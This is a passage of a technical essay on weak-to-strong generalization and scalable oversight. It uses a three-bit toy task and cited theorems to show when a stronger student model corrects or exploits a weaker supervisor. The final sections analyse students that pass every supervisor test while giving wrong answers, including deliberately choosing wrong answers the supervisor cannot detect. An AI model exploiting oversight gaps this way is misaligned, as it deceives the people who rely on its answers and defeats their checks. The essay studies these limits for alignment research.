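By this count, all three had information that the classifiers lacked, but two would have gained a single patient and the third would have lost nine.

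Radiologist 1's raw answers do even worse against a supervisor who predicts the cell average, about 0.72. Their squared error is 0.277, and the supervisor's is 0.203. The covariance is positive, at about 0.055, but the variance of yes-or-no answers adds more error than the covariance removes. A smaller step in the same direction, predicting 0.79 when radiologist 1 sees the condition and 0.49 otherwise, lowers the error to 0.187. Alur and colleagues prove that the best linear adjustment of this kind beats every function in the class by at least four times the squared covariance, less twice the tolerance. Finding that adjustment requires true answers.

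A source can carry such information without being more accurate overall. In another of their tasks, people and algorithms predicted from photographs whether groups had managed to get out of an escape room. A predictor built from shallow decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But among photographs to which the predictor gave roughly the same answer, the people's guesses still tracked the outcome.

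### Supervisors below the best of their class

Real weak labels will often be worse than the cell averages. Let m(x) be the average answer in the cell that contains x. If w belongs to F, then

E[(y − w)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − w)²], to within 2ε.

This follows from writing y − w as (y − m) + (m − w) and squaring. Within a cell, m is constant and y − m averages zero, so the cross term is −2Cov(w, y), which is at most 2ε in size. The first part of the error is the variation inside cells, which no function in F can reduce much. The second part is avoidable, since answers closer to the cell averages would reduce it.

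In the three-bit task, a supervisor that always answers 1 has a squared error of 0.25, half of which is avoidable. A student can remove that half by reading a single bit, answering 1/2 when g = 1 and 1 otherwise. The improvement would not show up in accuracy after rounding.

A supervisor with access to true answers could find its avoidable mistakes by testing, and repair them as before by adding a multiple of the test that exposed them. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) shows that a function in the class can make this repair on the inputs that share a label v, provided the class stays the same when its functions are rescaled or shifted by a constant. It also proves the converse for calibrated labels, that the class can detect any mistake it could fix. If some h in the class would lower the squared error on the inputs labelled v by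 α, then E[h · (y − v)] on those inputs is at least α/2.

A student can therefore beat a poor supervisor in two ways. It can move toward the cell averages, which gains at most E[(m − w)²], or it can track the truth inside cells. A better-trained supervisor of the same capacity would endorse most moves toward the cell averages. Moves inside cells are harder to judge, and the three-bit task shows how ill-equipped a supervisor can be to judge them.

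### Two opposite students

Let the supervisor answer with the cell averages, which are 1 when g = 0 and 1/2 when g = 1. Its squared error is 1/2 · 1/4 = 0.125, all of it on the inputs with g = 1. Two students copy the supervisor when g = 0. When g = 1, the correct student answers a XOR b and the inverted student answers the opposite:

| a | b | Truth | Supervisor | Correct student | Inverted student |
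|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Both students depart by exactly 1/2 on half of all inputs, so both have a misfit of 0.125. The correct student's departures always point toward the truth, for an overlap of 0.125, and the inverted student's always point away, for an overlap of −0.125. By the error identity, their squared errors are

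0.125 + 0.125 − 0.25 = 0 for the correct student, and

0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the inverted student.

These are the two ends of the range that the triangle inequality allows. The supervisor is right 75% of the time whichever way it rounds 1/2, while one student is right 100% of the time and the other 50%. With a perfect ceiling model, the performance gap recovered is 1 for the first student and −1 for the second.

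The weak labels give no reason to prefer either student, because both have the same squared loss against those labels on every input. Ability doesn't distinguish them either, since a model that can compute a XOR b can also compute its negation.

A supervisor who sees the answer and only one bit of the input can't tell the correct student from the inverted one either. Where g = 1, a test that accepts when the answer equals a accepts the correct student on the first and third rows of the table and the inverted student on the second and fourth, so each passes half the time. The students also match if the supervisor compares the answer with b or counts how often each student answers 1. A supervisor who could read both a and b could tell them apart with one question.

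Some wrong students are easier to recognize. A student that answers b whenever g = 1 is right in half of those cases, and the test that compares its answer with b always accepts. The supervisor can conclude that this student is using a function in F, which cannot improve on the cell average. One-bit tests can therefore show that some departures are not corrections, but they cannot distinguish the correct student from its exact opposite.

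### The flip argument

The tie also holds beyond three bits, on any set of inputs where the truth is 1 half the time and |E[f · (y − 1/2)]| ≤ ε for every f in F. The correct student answers y(x) on this set, and the inverted student answers 1 − y(x).

A test T takes an input and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, which could be a probability of acceptance or a grade. Call T built from F if T(x, 0) and T(x, 1), the grades it would give to each possible answer, are both functions in F. Because an answer s is a single bit,

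T(x, s) = T(x, 0) + s · t(x), where t(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0).

The correct student's average grade is therefore E[T(x, 0)] + E[t · y], and the inverted student's is E[T(x, 0)] + E[t · (1 − y)]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E[t · (2y − 1)] = 2E[T(x, 1) · (y − 1/2)] − 2E[T(x, 0) · (y − 1/2)].

Each expectation on the right is at most ε in absolute value, so the two grades differ by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, a student that is always right and one that is always wrong receive grades within 0.04 of each other.

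Casacuberta and colleagues use the same function t to show that true answers in a cell look like tosses of a biased coin. The flip argument adds only that reversing every toss of a fair coin gives another sequence of fair tosses. A third student that tossed a coin for each answer would on average be exactly halfway between the other two.

Over many answers, a supervisor might detect even a gap of 0.04 between the two students. But it could not identify which one is right unless it had learned from true answers whether the right student should score higher or lower on the test.

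Most cells are lopsided, and a student that was wrong on every input in such a cell would be easy to catch. If 90% of the correct answers were 1, it would answer 1 only 10% of the time. A student that inverts its answers only on the hardcore set inside the cell is harder to catch. In the earlier cell of 1,000 inputs, it answers 1 on the 100 inputs whose correct answer is 0, answers 0 on the 100 randomly chosen inputs whose correct answer is 1, and is correct everywhere else. It therefore answers 0 exactly 100 times, as the correct student does.

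The grades of these two students are close as well. Let b be the share of the less common answer, here 0.1. The students disagree on a share b of the cell where the truth is 1 and on another share b where it is 0, so their average grades differ by b · (E₁[t] − E₀[t]), where E₁ and E₀ are averages over the inputs whose true answer is 1 and 0. The hardcore-set argument already limits the difference between these averages to ε/(b(1 − b)) for any function in F. Since t is the difference of two such functions, the gap between the grades is at most 2ε/(1 − b), or about 0.022 when ε = 0.01. (The earlier caveat about the random choice of 100 ones applies here too.)

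But the subtler student is wrong on 20% of the cell, which gives it a squared error of 0.2. A supervisor who answers 0.9 throughout has a squared error of only 0.09. The supervisor would therefore be better off ignoring this student, but no test built from F clearly shows this.

### Chosen questions and checkable evidence

The flip argument depends on what the supervisor gets to see, which so far is a random input and a one-bit answer. Letting the supervisor choose its questions can be enough to break the tie. Suppose that, when g = 1, it knows that changing b always changes the answer. It takes an input with g = 1, asks the student about it, and then asks again with b set to 0. Two tests follow, and each reads only one bit of the original input:

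- The answer to the altered question should equal a, because a XOR 0 is a.
- The two answers should differ exactly when the original b was 1.

The inverted student always fails the first test but passes the consistency test in the second line, because flipping both answers leaves their relation unchanged. A student that is correct when b = 0 and inverted when b = 1 passes the first test and fails the second. Only a student that is correct on every input with g = 1 always passes both.

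Dwork and colleagues use this idea on a much larger scale. They build a sequence of increasingly hard functions in which a few answers about one function determine an answer about the next. A test with little computing power can then check a predictor's answers at each level by querying the same predictor one level down, even though the test could never compute those answers on its own. Because the predictor may be wrong on some inputs, they choose functions that let the test recover the answer at any point from answers at random points. They also conclude that people who audit risk-prediction programs should be able to query them, not just see past predictions.

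The supervisor can also check evidence that the student attaches to its answer. Suppose the student reports the values of a and b along with the answer. The supervisor checks that the reported bits give that answer, then picks one of the two at random and compares it with the input. To pass the first check, a student that answers wrongly must misreport at least one bit, so the supervisor catches each wrong answer with probability at least 1/2. The probability that ten wrong answers all go undetected is at most 1/1,024, while the correct student always passes.

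The proof of the flip argument breaks down here because the test's result now depends on the student's whole message. The message can carry information about the input that no single function in F could extract, such as a and b together, and the test no longer reduces to two functions of x. A longer message helps the supervisor only if it can compare the extra bits with the input. Otherwise, the inverted student could fill them with anything plausible. In principle, the theory of cells extends to truths several bits long, but the complexity of the partition that Casacuberta and colleagues use grows doubly exponentially with the number of bits.

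Evidence is most useful when an answer rests on many small judgments that the supervisor could make one at a time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, where a person could judge any passage but could not practically read them all. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share ρ of these judgments change. If the computation is robust, a student defending a wrong result must falsify more than a share ρ of the judgments it reports, and random checks will probably find one. If ρ is 0.1, the chance that 30 checks all miss is below 5%.

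The supervisor also has to confirm that the reported judgments lead to the stated result, without redoing the whole computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by returning the model to a saved state before each question, so that its answer cannot depend on earlier questions. In the paper's trial, the small judgments came from an image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. The supervisor consulted this classifier about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full computation, and a wrong result had less than one chance in a trillion of being accepted. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

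The robustness requirement limits which computations the supervisor can check this way, and Chen and colleagues point to an earlier proof that no method of this kind works for every computation. When a result depends on every judgment, a single false report can change it, so the supervisor would have to check them all. The XOR of many bits is an extreme case, because changing any one bit always changes the result. With two bits, checking one at random catches a false report at least half the time. With a thousand bits, the student needs to misreport only one, and a single random check finds it with probability 1/1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy where possible, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

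## The case that departures correct the supervisor

In the three-bit task, the correct student and the inverted student fit the weak labels equally well. The optimistic view of weak-to-strong generalization holds that such ties are rare in practice because pretraining has given the strong model a simple way to represent the right answers but no equally simple way to represent their opposites. Even poor labels can then identify the task.

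### Pointing to a task the student already represents

Charikar and colleagues compare a strong student to a person who speaks several languages and starts learning Italian. That person can work out much of Italian from features of Spanish and French, while someone who speaks only English knows fewer features that carry over. Similarly, fine-tuning may only need to find the right combination of features the model already computes, such as a weighted sum of the outputs of its last hidden layer.

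Weak labels can point the student to the right task even when some of them are wrong. If the student chooses from a list of yes-or-no functions that includes the truth, it can pick the one that agrees most often with the weak labels. When the supervisor is wrong on a share e of the inputs, the truth disagrees with the labels on that same share. A function that differs from the truth on a share r of the inputs disagrees with the labels on at least r − e of them, so the truth fits the labels better whenever r is greater than 2e. For example, labels that are wrong on 20% of the inputs rule out every function that differs from the truth on more than 40% of them, even if the wrong labels can't be identified.

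Closer rivals can fit the labels at least as well as the truth does if they share the supervisor's mistakes. In the three-bit task, a supervisor that always answers 1 is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. The inverted student differs from the truth on half of them, which is exactly 2e, so it disagrees with the labels as often as the correct student does. The function that copies the supervisor never disagrees with the labels, so a student with that function on its list will choose it. The optimistic case therefore needs a student that can represent the truth but cannot easily represent the supervisor's mistakes.

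### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about squared error. Let S be the student class, the set of functions that the student can reach in fine-tuning. The theorem has three assumptions:

- S is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- The truth y belongs to S.
- The student s has the smallest misfit E[(s − w)²] of any function in S, measured over all inputs and not just a sample.

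Under these assumptions,

E[(y − s)²] ≤ E[(y − w)²] − E[(s − w)²].

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose labels may lie outside S and contain any pattern of mistakes. The convexity assumption holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer, because the average of two weighted sums of the same features is also a weighted sum of those features.

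The proof treats s as the projection of w onto S, the point of S closest to w. Take a small step from s toward the truth, to s + t(y − s) with t between 0 and 1. This function is a weighted average of s and y, so it belongs to S, and its misfit cannot be smaller than that of s. Expanding the square gives

2t · E[(y − s)(s − w)] + t² · E[(y − s)²] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(y − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Now write the supervisor's mistake y − w as (y − s) + (s − w) and square it:

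E[(y − w)²] = E[(y − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(y − s)(s − w)].

The last term is not negative, so dropping it gives the theorem. Geometrically, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the side from supervisor to truth is the longest.

The proof uses the truth, y, only once, as the end point of the small step. If y were outside S, the step could leave S, and the minimization would not determine whether moving toward y increases the misfit.

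### What the projection preserves

For a linear class, which also contains all sums and multiples of its members, the projection has a second reading in terms of tests. This reading is a deduction from the proof. For any f in S, the function s + t · f is also in S, whether t is positive or negative. Since s has the smallest misfit, the slope at t = 0 must be zero, so

E[f(x) · (w(x) − s(x))] = 0, for every f in S.

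This is multiaccuracy with tolerance 0, with the weak labels in place of the truth and the student class as the tests. No test that the student could compute distinguishes it from its supervisor on average, so the student is a stand-in for its supervisor just as the Regularity Lemma provides a stand-in for the truth.

Adding E[f · (y − w)] to both sides shows what happens to the supervisor's biases:

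E[f · (y − s)] = E[f · (y − w)], for every f in S.

If the supervisor's labels are too low by 0.2 on average over some group, and the student class S contains the function that marks that group, the student's answers are also too low by 0.2 on average there. The student removes only the supervisor's errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest. If the true function is in S, the student's remaining error is exactly the inherited part, and its gain over the supervisor equals the misfit.

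The three-bit task shows how much depends on the class. The supervisor again answers with the cell averages, 1 when g = 0 and 1/2 when g = 1, for a squared error of 0.125. Suppose first that the student can only scale the true answer, so that S contains the functions c · y. The best multiple is

c = E[w · y] / E[y²] = 0.625 / 0.75 ≈ 0.833.

The misfit is then 0.104 and the student's error is 0.021, which add up to the supervisor's error of 0.125. When its predictions are rounded, this student is right on every input.

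Let z be the inverted student's pattern of answers. A student that can only scale z gets the same multiple and the same misfit as one that can only scale y, because z and y agree equally well with the weak labels. A student that has both features can output (y + z)/2, which equals the supervisor's answer on every input.

| Functions the student can use | What it learns | Misfit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
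| Multiples of y | 0.833y | 0.104 | 0.021 |
| Multiples of z | 0.833z | 0.104 | 0.4375 |
| Sums of multiples of y and z | w | 0 | 0.125 |

The weak labels are the same in all three rows, so whether the student corrects them, makes a serious mistake or copies them depends only on the student class. The theorem covers the first and third rows, but not the second, because the truth there is not a multiple of z. In the third row the misfit is zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least zero.

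### When the truth lies outside the student class

No real student class contains the truth exactly, so Charikar and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee in which the best function in the class has squared error ε and the student learns from n weak labels. The guarantee then weakens by terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4), which shrink slowly. An ε of 0.01 contributes a term of order 0.1, and halving the sampling term takes sixteen times as many labels.

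*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact account for linear classes. Let A be the lowest squared error that any function in S can reach, which is the error of a student trained on unlimited true labels. The supervisor's mistake w − y splits into a part inside S, which the student inherits, and a part outside, which it filters out. The student's error is A plus the inherited part, so

gain = filtered part − A.

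The inverted student in the second row filters out 0.104 of the supervisor's error, as the correct student does, but its gain is −0.3125 because no multiple of z comes closer to the truth than A = 0.417.

Nobody can compute the filtered part without true answers, whereas the misfit M is visible. Another short deduction connects the two. In the proof of the misfit theorem, only the part of y outside S can make the cross term negative, and that part has average square A. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the gain to the range

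M − 2√(AM) ≤ gain ≤ M + 2√(AM).

A gain is certain once M exceeds 4A. For example, if the student class could reach a squared error of 0.01 with true labels, any misfit above 0.04 would guarantee a net correction. The inverted student's gain is exactly at the bottom of the range, since 0.104 − 2√(0.417 · 0.104) = −0.3125.

An example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* reaches both ends of the range with the same labels. Let p, q and r be independent coins that come up +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2p + q + r, and the student can use only p and q, so it learns 2p + q and has a misfit of 1. If the truth is p/2 + r, the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. If the truth is −(p/2 + r), the student's error is 3 lower. Because the inputs, the labels and the student are identical in both cases, any procedure that uses them to predict whether the student improved on the supervisor must be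 wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs.

The experiments by Charikar and colleagues show the same ambiguity. In one, the supervisor's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, and the gain across 100 artificial tasks almost exactly equaled the misfit. When the team swapped the two networks, the student's error rose by about the misfit instead, because the supervisor was now nearly always right, so almost every departure was a mistake. The team produced the same reversal without a swap by cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. In this theory, a student's strength depends on the quality of its features for the task, which its size only roughly indicates.

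On real data, the team predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fats, using eight supervisors of different sizes. A rule based on the theorem is to choose the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest, and this rule picked the best student. Under the theorem's assumptions, that difference is also an upper limit on the student's error, but all eight students exceeded it by between 0.04 and 0.17, on errors of a little over 1. The assumptions held well enough to rank these students but not to guarantee a limit on their errors. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, and measuring that error takes correct answers for at least a sample of the data.

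### Corrections from neighboring inputs

A student that gives similar inputs the same answer cannot copy a wrong label without also giving wrong answers to similar inputs that are labeled correctly. It may therefore fail to copy the mistake, for a reason unrelated to convexity. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds a theory on this observation.

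A supervisor might label eight of ten paraphrases of the same film review correctly and two wrongly. A student that must give all ten the same label will disagree with the supervisor on two if its label is correct and on eight if it is wrong. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore favors the correct label.

The theory requires three definitions. Each input has a neighborhood, such as its paraphrases or the inputs with a similar internal representation. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer there and throughout the neighborhood. Expansion describes how the supervisor's right and wrong labels are mixed. Among the inputs with one particular true answer, take any set U of correctly labeled inputs on which some function in the student class is both robust and right. Expansion with factor c requires

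(share of mislabeled inputs that neighbor U) > c · (share of correctly labeled inputs in U),

for every such U above a minimum size. With c = 0.9, for example, a set that holds half of the correctly labeled inputs must have neighbors among more than 45% of the mislabeled ones.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate on inputs with this true answer, and assume that it is below 1/2. Lang and colleagues prove that if a student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the weak labels on a share D of these inputs, its true error rate is at most

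D + α(1 − 3c/2),

provided D is not too large. Inputs where the student is not robust add to this limit, in proportion to their share. If α = 0.2, c = 0.9 and D = 0.2, the student is wrong on at most 13% of the inputs, while the supervisor is wrong on 20%. They call this effect pseudolabel correction.

The theorem also implies that a robust student cannot fit the labels perfectly. The supervisor's error rate is at most the student's error rate plus their disagreement D, so α is at most 2D + α(1 − 3c/2). D is therefore at least 3cα/4, or 13.5% in the example. A student that disagrees with its labels less often than this must treat some neighbors differently.

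The second effect, coverage expansion, concerns inputs that the supervisor does not label. If these have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled inputs, a robust student's error on them is also limited. In the ideal case of c = 1, the limit is (D − α)/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, the limit is 10%.

These results are weak inside a hardcore set. The supervisor barely beats chance there, so its error rates on the two true answers add up to almost 1 and cannot both be clearly below 1/2. The set alone does not contain enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Corrections there have to come from neighbors outside the set, where the supervisor does better, and the student has to connect hard inputs with easy ones in a way the supervisor does not.

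Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, with a very crude supervisor. It called a review positive if the word "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and gave no label otherwise. A student that counts words could reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else. They instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text, and used a paraphrasing model to find neighbors. Their figures for the worst of five training runs were:

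| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Measured expansion c | Limit from the theorem | Student's error | Student's error on unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on positive reviews, where expansion was low. On reviews without labels, the student did far better than guessing. Checking all possible sets is computationally intractable, so the measured values of c come from a random search for the set that expands least, and the true values could be lower.

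Anyone can measure a student's robustness by showing it paraphrases. Measuring expansion requires true answers, because it depends on knowing which weak labels are wrong. A supervisor could therefore confirm that a student treats similar inputs alike without learning whether the answers it extends from one input to another are correct.

### Other losses and students that average

Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove a version of the misfit theorem for cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the label. The gain is at least the misfit measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof requires the student to minimize it in the opposite direction from ordinary training. The proof also needs a convex set of classifiers, which the usual classifiers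 do not form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments with k around 100, the gains followed the misfit closely.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumptions that the class is convex and contains the truth. It treats the supervisor as a random draw from those that different training data could have produced, and averages over the draws. If a given student's answer on each input equals the average answer of all the supervisors that could have led to that student, then s − w averages to zero for that student. The truth does not vary with the draw, so the cross term E[(y − s)(s − w)] also averages to zero, and the expected gain equals the expected misfit. The guarantee weakens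 in proportion to the distance between the student's answer and that average.

Such a student gains by removing what varies from one supervisor to the next. Xu and colleagues imitated this by training several supervisors on separate portions of the data and combining their labels, and the resulting students had lower test loss than students of a single supervisor. Combining labels does not remove mistakes that all the supervisors share. In the three-bit task, every supervisor that outputs the cell averages gives 1/2 when g = 1, so combining any number of them still gives 1/2.

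Xu and colleagues also study the effect of the student's size in a linear example with fewer weak labels than the supervisor has weights. As the student grows, its answers approach the average of the possible supervisors, which guarantees a gain. The misfit also shrinks, though not to zero, so a larger student gains more reliably but by a smaller amount. In their experiments with language models, training on cross-entropy in both directions helped when the labels were uncertain. On one dataset of human preferences, it raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 67.9% to 70.9%.

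*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts an upper limit on the student's gain by proving that its KL error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Ordinary training reduces the misfit, so the better it succeeds, the less room the student has to improve on the supervisor. A similar bound applies to calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For yes-or-no questions, the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−M)), where M is the KL misfit. At M = 0.01 this is about 0.1, so the bound allows a student that stays close to a well-calibrated supervisor to give probabilities that are off by ten percentage points on average.

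### Students that could copy their supervisor but stop early

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that the gains in the misfit and expansion theorems come from preventing the student from fitting the supervisor's answers. Such a student might be merely different from its supervisor rather than stronger. They study a student that can represent everything its supervisor can and much more. Both are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has a limited number of units and learns the true labels as well as those units permit. The student has far more units, starts with its second-layer weights at zero and learns from the supervisor's labels by gradient descent.

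If training continues to the end, the student copies the supervisor. But gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. When the truth consists of patterns that the student learns quickly, and the supervisor's mistakes consist mostly of patterns it learns slowly, stopping at the right time lets the student learn the truth without most of the mistakes.

The improvement can be large. Let L be the supervisor's squared error, in units where the truth has an average square of 1. For one family of linear networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error falls to the order of L², and that it cannot fall below that order for any network of this type with an optimally trained supervisor. With L = 0.1, the best possible student would have an error of around 0.01, up to constant factors. A supervisor with a large error therefore cannot produce a nearly perfect student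 in this setting.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that networks with the common ReLU activation also reach the L² limit when the truth is a single pattern of fixed complexity. Their proof assumes an approximation that closely matches simulations. Truths that mix several patterns are harder, because the best time to stop training for one pattern can be too early or too late for another. In one of their mixtures, the best student's error is of order L^(5/3) instead of L². In another, the supervisor is too small to learn one component of the truth, and no stopping time reduces the student's error below the supervisor's by more than a constant factor. They conclude that the student can suppress the random part of its supervisor's error but cannot recover what the supervisor could not represent.

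The three-bit task illustrates this limit. Let k(x) be 0 when g = 0, and when g = 1 let it be +1 if a and b differ and −1 if they match. A supervisor limited to F misses this pattern, and the pattern's average product with the weak labels is zero. If k is one of the patterns that the student learns separately, each at its own speed, its weight starts at zero and gradient descent never moves it. The student would then predict 1/2 on every hard input, even if it could represent XOR perfectly. The student that could only scale y did better because its single feature tied its answers on hard inputs to its answers on easy ones, which the supervisor labeled correctly.

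### Gains without a stronger student

If the student gains by leaving out part of the supervisor's error, it may not need to be more capable than the supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that in linear regression, a student with stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) can outperform a supervisor that overfitted its own training data. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a related effect in which limiting the student, for example by training it for fewer steps, filters out noise in the supervisor's less important weights.

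Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove even these differences in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their supervisor and student are both linear models with p weights, trained by the same rule, which picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from m of the supervisor's answers. If m is at least p, the student recovers the supervisor's weights exactly, so it does no better than the supervisor. If m is smaller, the student keeps only part of the supervisor's weights, and it keeps more in the directions where the inputs vary most.

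Whether this helps depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion and does not gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi also consider inputs whose variance in the i-th direction falls off as i^(−β). For β between 1 and 2, and with m and p both large, the student outperforms the supervisor whenever the ratio m/p is fixed below 1. For somewhat larger β, it does so only when that ratio is above a threshold. Giving the student more features than the supervisor adds a second possible bottleneck, but if neither labels nor features are scarce, the student copies the supervisor again. They note that in a large study of language models, adding more of the supervisor's labels also eventually removed the gain.

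These students correct mistakes that a supervisor of the same capacity would have avoided with better training or luck. They improve on the supervisor, but not on the hardcore inputs.

### Learning what the supervisor cannot detect

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a nonlinear student can go further on artificial images. Each image has three patches. One contains only noise, and the other two contain marks that depend on the true answer. Some marks are easy for a linear model to use. Others are hard because their sign can be plus or minus, which makes their effects on a linear model cancel. Every linear model is wrong exactly half the time on images that contain only hard marks, so those images are a hardcore set for the supervisor, a linear network. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can detect a hard mark with either sign.

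The student learns the hard marks from images that contain both kinds. In those images, the easy mark lets the supervisor give the right label, which the student can then associate with the hard mark. It can then classify images that contain only hard marks, although the supervisor's labels for those are no better than chance. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student's test error comes close to zero while the student still disagrees with a good share of the weak labels. In their experiments, continuing to train the student until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the supervisor's. With less data, the student may memorize noise instead, and whether that ruins its answers depends on how many examples it has.

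Moniri and Hassani describe a similar division of labor, in which the student learns easy features of the task from its supervisor and draws on its pretraining for the hard ones. Both results support the optimistic view on inputs that the supervisor cannot judge, where that view is most in doubt. But both depend on a link between those inputs and the ones the supervisor can judge. Suppose that each hard mark meant the opposite whenever no easy mark was present. The supervisor would still guess on the images without easy marks, so its labels would not reveal the change, and a student that had learned the hard marks from the other images would get nearly all of these images wrong.

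## The case that departures exploit the supervisor

The example with the reversed hard marks shows that a student can go wrong on inputs its supervisor cannot judge, even when nothing rewards wrong answers. On the pessimistic view, training also often rewards things other than the truth, such as sounding helpful or pleasing a grader. Where none of the supervisor's tests separates right answers from wrong ones, the tests do not counteract these rewards, so even a weak reward can determine the student's answer.

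### Another objective, subject to every test

Call anything else that training rewards a side objective, and let r(x), between 0 and 1, be what it pays for answering 1 instead of 0 on input x. A student that exploits its supervisor as fully as possible maximizes

E[r(x) · s(x)]

while passing every test in F on every cell. In a cell P with average answer v, passing means that

|E[f(x) · (s(x) − v) | x in P]| ≤ ε, for every f in F.

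By the partition theorem, the true answers meet this condition, so a correct student passes as well.

A short deduction limits the damage that a passing student can do. F contains the function that equals 1 everywhere, so the student's average answer in the cell must be within ε of v. Since all answers lie between 0 and 1, (y − s)² is at most |y − s|, which is at most y + s and also at most (1 − y) + (1 − s). Averaging over the cell gives

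E[(y − s)² | x in P] ≤ 2b + ε,

where b is again the smaller of v and 1 − v. The truth's variance in the cell is b(1 − b), which is at least b/2, so 2b is at most four times that variance.

Exploitation therefore reduces accuracy only within cells where the true answers vary. A passing student cannot move a cell's average by more than ε, but it can give the right number of 1s to the wrong inputs. For yes-or-no answers, its error rate is at most twice that of always giving each cell's more common answer, plus ε. If the common answers are right 98% of the time, an exploiting student is wrong on at most about 4% of inputs. The inverted student reaches this limit, since it is wrong on 50% of inputs and the common answers are wrong on 25%.

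The bound assumes a supervisor that runs every test in F, but a real grader runs only a few, so more mistakes can go undetected. The bound also doesn't cover cells that are too small to test. It counts all mistakes equally, so a side objective could concentrate the 4% on the inputs that matter most without violating it.

The same condition restricts which side objectives a student can serve. If a side objective r belongs to F, then r is one of the tests, and the student can gain at most ε from it compared with answering v throughout. The student can gain more than ε only from an objective outside F. For example, a student rewarded for saying yes to one group of applicants can gain almost nothing without being detected if the supervisor can recognize the group and checks for it.

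How much such an objective costs depends on its relation to the truth. Add two more fair coin flips, c and d, to the three-bit task, and let F read any one of the five bits. Suppose that each student below gives the right answer when g = 0 and follows its side objective when g = 1:

| When g = 1, the objective pays for answering 1 if | Wrong answers, share of all inputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
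| a and b differ | 0% | 0 |
| c and d differ | 25% | 0.25 |
| a and b match | 50% | 0.5 |

No one-bit test can distinguish these students. The supervisor's squared error is 0.125, so an objective unrelated to the truth is enough to double it. The pessimistic case therefore needs a reason to expect an objective that differs from the truth, though not one that opposes it. The optimistic response is that the student already represents the truth in a simple way, so a side objective would have to be strong enough to make the student depart from it.

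A weak side objective can change rounded answers first where the supervisor is unsure, even if nothing in the student represents what the supervisor knows. Suppose that training can set each answer s freely and minimizes (s − v)² − λ · r · s, where v is the weak label, λ is the strength of the side objective, and r may now be negative. The minimum is at s = v + λr/2. With λr = −0.1, an answer of 0.9 drops to 0.85 and still rounds to 1, while an answer of 0.5 drops to 0.45 and now rounds to 0.

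### Error, drift and choice

A student can reach the inverted answers in at least three ways. It may have learned the pattern backwards (honest error). A side objective may have pulled its answers away from the truth during training (drift). Or the student may represent both the right answer and the supervisor's limits, and give the wrong answer because the supervisor will not notice (deliberate choice).

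If all three students give the same answer on every input, no test that uses only inputs and answers can distinguish them. Even a test with unlimited capacity and access to the true answers would show only that the students are wrong. The error identity and the bound above have the same limitation, since they depend only on the answers, the labels and the truth.

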